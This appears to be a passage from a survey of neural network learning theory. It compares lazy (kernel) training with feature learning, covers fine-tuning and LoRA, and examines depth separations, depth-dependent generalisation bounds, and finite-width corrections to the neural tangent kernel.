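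On some tasks, the kernel came within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning when the researchers used the blank, but the gap on those tasks reached 16 points when they added a new output layer instead. They proved that fine-tuning becomes lazy as width grows if wider pretrained models come ever closer to solving the task before any fine-tuning. The measurements only partly fit this explanation. On MNLI, the pretrained model was already much better than chance, yet the kernel did poorly. On two other sentence-pair tasks, the model started near chance and the kernel came close to fine-tuning.

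The kernel view also helps to explain LoRA, which fine-tunes a network by training pairs of small added matrices. One matrix in each pair starts at random values and the other at zero, so at first LoRA uses a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections approximately preserve inner products if they keep enough dimensions, so LoRA's kernel is nearly the same as that of full fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues proved that if full fine-tuning is lazy, LoRA follows nearly the same path.

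### Between reusing features and changing them

Lazy fine-tuning keeps the pretrained features but cannot concentrate on the few that a new task needs. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analysed this trade-off in a two-layer version of the diagonal linear network that Woodworth and colleagues studied, in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. After pretraining, they keep the hidden weights and reset the output weights to a chosen size. Among the solutions that fit the new data perfectly, fine-tuning then selects the one with the smallest total penalty on its coefficients. The penalty is lower for inputs that pretraining used.

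How much lower depends on the imbalance λ between the layers before pretraining. λ is 1 if only the first layer has non-zero weights and −1 if only the second does. With small initial weights and output weights reset to zero, the formula gives the following penalties for a coefficient of 1. The "used" input also had a coefficient of 1 in the pretraining task.

| Imbalance λ | Penalty, used input | Penalty, unused input | Effect of doubling a used coefficient |
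|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1.05 | 4.11 | × 2.6 |
| 0 | 0.23 | 2.95 | × 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 2.61 | × 3.8 |

With λ = 1, the penalty on an unused input is about 21 times that on a used one, so training strongly favours the pretrained features. But doubling a coefficient nearly quadruples its penalty, as with a sum of squares, so training spreads the solution over many of these features. With λ = −0.9, the penalty on an unused input is only four times that on a used one. Doubling a coefficient now raises its penalty by a factor closer to 2, as with the ℓ1 norm, so training favours solutions that use few features. Anguita and colleagues proved that no initialisation can favour both pretrained features and few features at full strength.

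The best compromise depends on the new task. In their simulations, pretraining used 10% of the inputs. Lowering λ raised the test error when the new task used all of those inputs, but reduced it when the new task used only a tenth of them, because the network could reuse its features and still select among them. Their formula for the test error relies on a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but it agreed with the simulations.

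They also pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the CIFAR-100 classes and fine-tuned it on the remaining two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Shrinking the initial weights of all but the last stage of the network before pretraining improved accuracy on the new classes. Fine-tuning then compressed the last-layer features into fewer dimensions, most of which the pretrained network had already used. The theory predicts this behaviour between the lazy and fully adaptive extremes. However, accuracy did not improve steadily as the early weights shrank, and the experiment did not control how many features the tasks shared.

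## Why do so many results stop at two or three layers, and what changes with depth?

The networks in the previous section have many layers, but most theorems about adaptive training cover networks with one hidden layer. Lazy training can be analysed at any fixed depth, as in Jacot and colleagues' frozen-kernel result and Cao and Gu's guarantee for SGD, because a linearised network is linear in the weights of every layer. Depth makes the analysis harder once the weights move far enough for changes in one layer to alter what another layer has to learn.

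In a two-layer network with fixed output weights, every hidden neuron receives the same unchanging input x, and the other neurons affect its gradient only through the error in the output. A theorist can therefore follow one typical neuron and summarise the others by that error. With a second hidden layer, the upper neurons receive the outputs of the lower ones, which change while the upper neurons learn. The gradients of the lower neurons pass through the upper weights, which also change.

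Suppose a network's output is vw, the product of two trained weights in successive layers. If both start at 1 and rise by 0.1, the output rises by 0.21, and the first-order approximation predicts 0.20. If both start at 0.01 and rise by 1, the output rises by 1.02, but the approximation predicts only 0.02. Many proofs for two-layer networks avoid such products by freezing the output weights. With two hidden layers to train, products between trained weights remain even when the output weights are frozen.

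*Robustness in deep learning* (2022) proves a theorem about two-layer networks outside the lazy regime and gives similar reasons for not going deeper. In a deep network, the training dynamics and the gap between the initial kernel matrix and its average are both more complicated, so it is hard to separate the effect of width on early weight changes from the effect of initialisation.

### Keeping the second-order terms

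Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) gave one of the first proofs to handle these products, in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*. They studied which functions a large ReLU network can learn when its output weights stay at their random initial values and SGD trains the layers below. The inputs have length one but can otherwise follow any distribution.

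For two-layer networks, the targets are sums of p terms of the form φ(u · x)(v · x), where φ is smooth and u and v are fixed directions. This class includes smaller two-layer networks with smooth activations. For three-layer networks, each term is a product of a nested function and a simpler one:

Φ(Σⱼ αⱼ φⱼ(uⱼ · x)) × Σⱼ βⱼ ψⱼ(vⱼ · x)

The network learns to do almost as well as the best function in the class. The width and the number of examples it needs are polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess loss, and in the complexity of the smooth functions. For φ(z) = Σ cᵢzⁱ, the complexity is

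C = C* × Σ (i + 1)^1.75 |cᵢ|

where C* is a large constant. With two layers and one output, SGD needs about C²p²/ε² steps, each on one example. The number of examples hardly depends on the width.

A polynomial bound can still be enormous. Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a value for C*, and their theorem requires ε to be below 1/(pC). For a single term with φ(z) = z, the complexity is then about 33,600, so ε must be below 0.00003 and the theorem requires about 10¹⁸ steps. With three layers, the complexities compound. If the outer function is Φ(z) = z^q, the number of examples needed grows roughly as the inner functions' complexity to the power 2q + 2.

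In the three-layer proof, let V₀ and W₀ be the initial weights of the upper and lower hidden layers, and V and W their changes during training. With the activation patterns held fixed, the linearised network contains the products V₀W and VW₀ but not VW. Allen-Zhu and colleagues go beyond the NTK by keeping VW, and they show that V and W can be chosen to make this term alone close to the target.

They then have to show that SGD can find such a choice. Their proof changes both layers at once, multiplying the changes to each lower neuron's incoming and outgoing weights by the same random sign. The first-order effects average to zero, but the second-order effect remains because the sign appears twice in the product VW and cancels. In the small example, let v = 0.1 and w = 0.2. Raising both by 0.5 gives an output of 0.42, and lowering both by 0.5 gives 0.12. The average is 0.27, which exceeds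 the starting output of 0.02 by 0.5². So whenever some VW would improve the fit, the loss curves downwards in some direction, and SGD with added noise can escape along it.

This training is not lazy, because as many as m^0.999 of the m neurons in the upper hidden layer can switch between active and inactive on an input, and restoring the initial activation pattern after training would make the output meaningless. It also differs from ordinary SGD by adding noise, random signs, weight decay and an explicit penalty on the weights. Without the random signs, the required number of examples grows at least as fast as m^1.5.

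In an experiment with four-dimensional inputs, a three-layer network learned a target of this nested kind better than a two-layer network or either network's NTK. But the theorem does not prove that two layers must do worse, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues left the extension to more layers open.

### A nested function that two layers cannot learn efficiently

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, supplied a proof that two layers do worse. Their target is

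y = g(xᵀAx)

where x lies on a sphere in d dimensions, A is an unknown symmetric matrix and g is an unknown function of one variable. The hidden feature is quadratic here, unlike the linear feature θ · x of a single-index model, so turning individual neurons towards one direction is not enough to find it. Nichani and colleagues also require A to spread its weight over many directions, so the target does not reduce to a function of a few linear features.

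Their network has three layers of weights. The first stays at its random initial values, the second starts at zero and takes one large gradient step, and the output layer then trains to the end. After the large step, every neuron in the second hidden layer responds to the same function of the input:

feature(x) ∝ average over the examples of yᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K is the inner product of the first layer's activations on the two inputs. This average shrinks the degree-k part of the target by a factor of order d^k. The target is even and has its mean subtracted, so it has no linear or constant part, and the quadratic part dominates. In high dimensions, xᵀAx is nearly Gaussian and nearly independent of any quadratic function uncorrelated with it. The quadratic part of g(xᵀAx) is therefore close to a multiple of xᵀAx, as long as g has a non-zero average slope. Once the network has this feature, the output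 layer only has to fit the one-dimensional curve g.

A kernel method has to learn the high-degree parts of the target from scratch. The three-layer network infers them from the quadratic part. For d = 100 and a polynomial g of degree 4, leaving out constants and logarithms, the difference is large:

| Guarantee | Examples | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy network | d⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Three layers, method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues | d⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
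| Three layers, Nichani and colleagues | d⁴ | 10⁸ |
| The same, if the first activation has no constant or linear part | d² | 10,000 |

For two-layer networks that learn features, they conjecture that the exponent also has to grow with the degree of g. They prove a lower bound for one case, ReLU(xᵀAx) minus its mean, where half of A's eigenvalues are 1/√d and the other half are −1/√d. This function is constant unless more than half of the squared length of x lies in a certain d/2-dimensional subspace. For a two-layer network to approximate it with squared error ε, its width or its largest weight must be at least about exp(c·log(dε)/√ε), for a constant c. So to match the three-layer network's error as d grows, a two-layer network needs either a number of neurons that grows faster than any polynomial in d, or weights so large that gradient descent would need more than a polynomial number of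 steps to reach them.

The three-layer guarantee in this case also has an error of order d^(−1/6) that more data cannot remove. The factor d^(−1/6) is 0.46 at d = 100 and falls to 0.1 only at a million dimensions, so the separation concerns very high dimensions. It is still much more practical than an earlier separation for functions that test whether a point lies outside a ball, which needed about d³⁶ examples according to Nichani and colleagues.

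The proof works because one layer is frozen and another moves only once. Nichani and colleagues call analysing both hidden layers as they train together "incredibly challenging". Joint training might matter a lot, because a lower layer trained on its own can learn a slightly wrong feature. As a rough analogy, suppose z is a standard Gaussian variable and the regression target is z + 0.1z³. The best linear fit has a slope of 1.3, because the linear term absorbs part of the cubic one. Adding a cubic term to the model brings the slope back to 1.

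In *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li proved that something similar happens in certain deep networks with quadratic activations. The lower layers first learn approximate features, and training the higher layers then removes error that had distorted those features. The networks can learn, in polynomial time, polynomials whose degree grows with the dimension, which kernel methods provably cannot do. But the architecture and the targets are designed for each other.

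The more recent paper *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) returns to training one layer after another. It studies targets with several levels of hidden features, where each level has fewer dimensions than the one below. Each stage of training reduces the dimension of the problem for the next stage, so a deep network needs far fewer examples than a shallow one. The proof also uses a controlled training procedure.

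### How lazy guarantees depend on depth

In the lazy regime the theorems do cover deep networks, but the constants get much worse. Recent versions state their condition on the data as a margin. The data are separable with margin γ if, in the linearised network, moving the weights one unit in some fixed direction raises the output for the correct class by at least γ on every training example. Moving about (log T)/γ in that direction then reduces the training loss to about 1/T, so a larger margin means the weights need to move less. This condition is weaker than requiring the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix to be positive, and that eigenvalue tends to zero as the dataset grows.

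With a good margin, the bounds can also fall faster than the R/√n of the earlier Rademacher argument, where R is the distance and n the number of examples. For a smooth loss, the generalisation gap is at most of order

complexity × √(training loss) + complexity²

up to logarithms. When the training loss is close to zero only the square is left, so a complexity of 0.1 gives a gap of about 0.01. The bounds are then of order R²/n, or 1/(γ²n).

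Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, used algorithmic stability to obtain this rate for deep networks with smooth activations. The test loss is at most of order e^(O(L))/(γ²n), where L here counts hidden layers. They also show, without assuming a margin, that with a small enough learning rate the expected gap is at most 2.2/n times the sum of the training losses over all steps. If the training loss is 1/t at step t, the bound after 1,000 steps on 1,000 examples is 0.016.

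However, the width has to be at least of order ρ^(6L+4), where ρ is the distance to some weights that fit the data. The permitted distance therefore grows with the width m only like m^(1/(6L+4)). At a width of one million, this is 4.0 for one hidden layer but only 1.24 for ten, before dividing by a constant of 6. Taheri and colleagues call the required width poly-logarithmic, which is true of how it grows with the number of examples if L and γ stay fixed.

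*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2025) replaced the exponential dependence on depth with a polynomial one. For ReLU networks, the result requires a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, times the input dimension and logarithmic factors, and gives a test loss of order L⁶/(γ²n) at most. The table compares these results for ten hidden layers and a margin of 0.1, again without constants and logarithms. It includes a 2021 bound by Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu, in the form that Taheri and colleagues report.

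| Guarantee | Width needed | For L = 10, γ = 0.1 | Bound on the gap or test loss | With 10 billion examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu | L²²/γ⁸ | 10³⁰ | 4^L √(m/n)/γ² | 10¹⁸ |
| Taheri and colleagues | (1/γ)^(6L+4) | 10⁶⁴ | e^(O(L))/(γ²n) | 0.01, if e^(O(L)) means 4^L |
| Li and colleagues | L¹⁶/γ⁸ | 10²⁴ | L⁶/(γ²n) | 0.01 |

Even the smallest of these widths is far too large to use in practice. Two neighbouring layers with 10²⁴ neurons each would have 10⁴⁸ weights between them, while the strongest models have trillions in total. A margin of 0.1 is also optimistic. In the noisy XOR problem that Li and colleagues used as a test case, the margin γ shrinks in inverse proportion to the input dimension.

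Replacing the exponential factor with a polynomial one makes little difference at 10 layers, because 4¹⁰ and 10⁶ are both about a million. At 30 layers, 4³⁰ is about 10¹⁸, while 30⁶ is about 7 × 10⁸. Some earlier bounds were not exponential in depth. Cao and Gu's is linear, and the 2021 paper gives a second bound that is polynomial in L, but with these values of L and γ that bound falls to 0.1 only at a width of about 10⁴⁰.

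The exponential factor comes from multiplying the layers' spectral norms. For a randomly initialised ReLU layer of the usual scale, this norm is about 2.8, so the product over ten layers is about 33,000, even though each layer leaves the length of a typical vector almost unchanged. Li and colleagues instead bounded the change in the hidden activations directly. They chose a finite set of inputs dense enough that every possible input is close to one in the set, and proved that training changes the activations on all of these by at most about L²R/√m. The size of this set grows exponentially with depth, but the required width depends on that size only through its logarithm.

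The experiments used two-layer networks with 128 hidden neurons. The test error was about 0.15d²/n, which matches the predicted rate in n and d, but because all the networks had two layers, the experiments don't test whether L⁶ is realistic.

### Does depth help a lazy network?

Depth adds little to a lazy fully connected network. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) cites a result of Bietti and Bach that, for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the ReLU kernel can represent the same class of functions at every depth. Any advantage of depth in such a problem has to come from training that changes the features, as in the three-layer separation.

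Extreme depth makes a frozen kernel useless for predicting new inputs. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) proved that the limiting kernel is trivial if the width goes to infinity first and then the depth. For example, if the kernel is 1 for an input with itself and 0.25 for any two different inputs, kernel regression can still fit every training example, but it makes the same prediction for every new input.

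St-Arnaud and colleagues showed that increasing the depth slowly enough as the dataset grows, and stopping training at a suitable time, avoids this collapse. Their result keeps the depth negligible compared with the width, a condition the frozen kernel also depends on.

### Wide networks that are also deep

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected ReLU networks whose depth L and width m are both large. They proved that at initialisation

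average of K(x, x)² ≈ e^(5L/m) × (average of K(x, x))²

up to constant factors. If L stays fixed while m grows, the exponent goes to zero, in line with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues. If L/m stays fixed, the kernel remains random however wide the network is.

The randomness builds up because the random effects of the layers multiply together. In a network without activation functions and with m neurons per layer, each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/m. With 1,000 neurons per layer, this variance is only 0.002. For an input of length 1, the squared length still averages 1 at any depth, but the average of its square grows to 1.02 after ten layers and 7.4 after 1,000.

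Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, derived the exact limit for ReLU networks. When the inputs have far fewer dimensions than the layers have neurons, their formula gives:

| Depth/width | Layers at width 1,000 | Standard deviation of K(x, x), relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 240% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 740% |

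These figures describe the variation between random initialisations. Multiplying the output by a constant, as Chizat and colleagues did to make training lazy, does not change them.

The kernel of such a network also moves. Hanin and Nica calculated the average relative change in K(x, x) after one SGD step on the input x. Per unit of learning rate, it is of order

(L²/(m n₀)) × e^(5L/m)

where n₀ is the input dimension. At fixed depth this shrinks like 1/m. If depth, width and input dimension all grow in proportion, it does not shrink, so a wide network need not be lazy if it is also deep. The proof covers a single input and a single step, and does not establish that the change is useful.

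Both results assume the usual initialisation for ReLU networks, where the weights have variance 2/m. Seleznova and Kutyniok found that with a smaller variance, the kernel becomes nearly deterministic as depth and width grow together, and its relative change in the first step goes to zero. But the gradients shrink with depth. If the variance is 10% below the usual value, the part of the kernel that comes from the weights is smaller by a factor of about 30,000 after 100 layers. With a variance above the usual value, the gradients explode and the relative change in the kernel grows without limit.

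Practical fully connected and convolutional networks are usually much wider than they are deep, so they belong near the top of the table. Hanin and Nica also note that gradient training of fully connected ReLU networks becomes numerically unstable unless L/m is fairly small. They conjecture that there is a useful middle range, where L/m is small but not zero and the network learns features weakly.

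In that range, one can correct the infinite-width theory. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) computes the first correction in powers of 1/m layer by layer. The corrected averages matched those of randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above. For ReLU, the average of K(x, x) needs no correction at any width, so finite width affects this entry only through its fluctuations.

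### Deep networks that learn features

Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another, are the simplest case in which all the layers learn together. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a suitably aligned start, the components of the target separate. If L layers share the work equally, the learned strength s of a component with target strength σ follows

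ds/dt = L s^(2 − 2/L) (σ − s)

For L = 1, the speed depends only on the remaining error. With more layers, it also depends on the component's current size, so a component that starts small grows slowly at first, and stronger components are learned sooner. The table's third column shows two components with strengths 1 and 0.5 that both start at 0.001. The last column gives the distance, √L × 100^(1/L), that the weights travel to learn a component of strength 100 from a start near zero.

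| Weight layers | Stronger component | Weaker component at that moment | Distance for strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half learned | 50% learned | 100 |
| 2 | half learned | 6% learned | 14 |
| 3 | half learned | 1.2% learned | 8.0 |

Simon and colleagues report that depth, small initial weights and SGD noise all strengthen this tendency to learn one component at a time. The last column shows that the three-layer network moves less than a tenth as far as the one-layer network, even though each network learns exactly the same function. Distance travelled therefore can't be used to compare how much networks of different depths have learned.

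Dynamical mean-field theory, which Bordelon and Pehlevan applied to feature learning in 2022, gives the most complete description of deep non-linear networks. Under a scaling such as μP, it describes a typical neuron in each infinitely wide layer, driven by random signals from the layers above and below. The statistics of those signals depend in turn on averages over neurons, so one has to solve for both together.

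The averages are kernels with one entry for each pair of examples at each pair of training times. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, each kernel has 10¹² entries, which limits the calculation to small problems. The solution describes how features change in a given training run but does not by itself bound the test error.

That theory holds the depth fixed. *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, a 2026 talk by Li, extended Hanin and Nica's calculation to a full description of one training step when depth and width grow together. To keep the signal stable, the activation has to approach a straight line as the network grows. For a leaky ReLU at width m, the slopes on the two sides differ from 1 by about 1/√m, or 1% at a width of 10,000. The learning rate also has to shrink like 1/L, where L is the depth. The inner products between hidden activations then change by an amount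 that does not vanish, although the weight updates are too small to count as maximal under μP. Describing many steps is still future work.

Residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input, have their own infinite-depth limits. According to Simon and colleagues, in a network with L layers, scaling each layer's contribution by 1/L makes the signal change smoothly with depth, while scaling it by 1/√L makes it diffuse randomly. Transformers trained under the two scalings reach different solutions, and it is unclear which limit is more relevant to practice. Simon and colleagues conclude that each solvable non-linear model captures one part of feature learning and that no unified theory has emerged.

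### Which shallow results carry over

Some shallow results are therefore much more trustworthy than others for deep networks. In the table, "open" means that the analysis in this or an earlier section covers only one trained hidden layer.

| Result for shallow networks | Status | With more layers |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel freezes as width grows | extended | Holds at any fixed depth |
| A short distance guarantees low test error in the lazy regime | extended | Holds, but the required widths are far beyond any real network |
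| An infinite-width limit is either lazy or feature-learning | extended | Holds at any fixed depth, for a fixed number of steps |
| Gradient flow preserves the imbalance between neighbouring layers | extended | Holds in deep linear networks, with related laws for ReLU networks |
| Great width is enough to make training lazy under the NTK scaling | fails | The kernel can move if depth grows in proportion to width |
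| The features a network learns are directions in the input space | fails | Three-layer networks can learn quadratic features |
| Lei and Xie's bound from the movement of each neuron stays below 1 | open | Proved and tested with one hidden layer |
| Useful features appear long before overfitting | open | Montanari and Urbani analysed two-layer networks |
| Reusing examples lets SGD find a hidden direction from about d examples | open | The proofs train one hidden layer, usually before the output layer |
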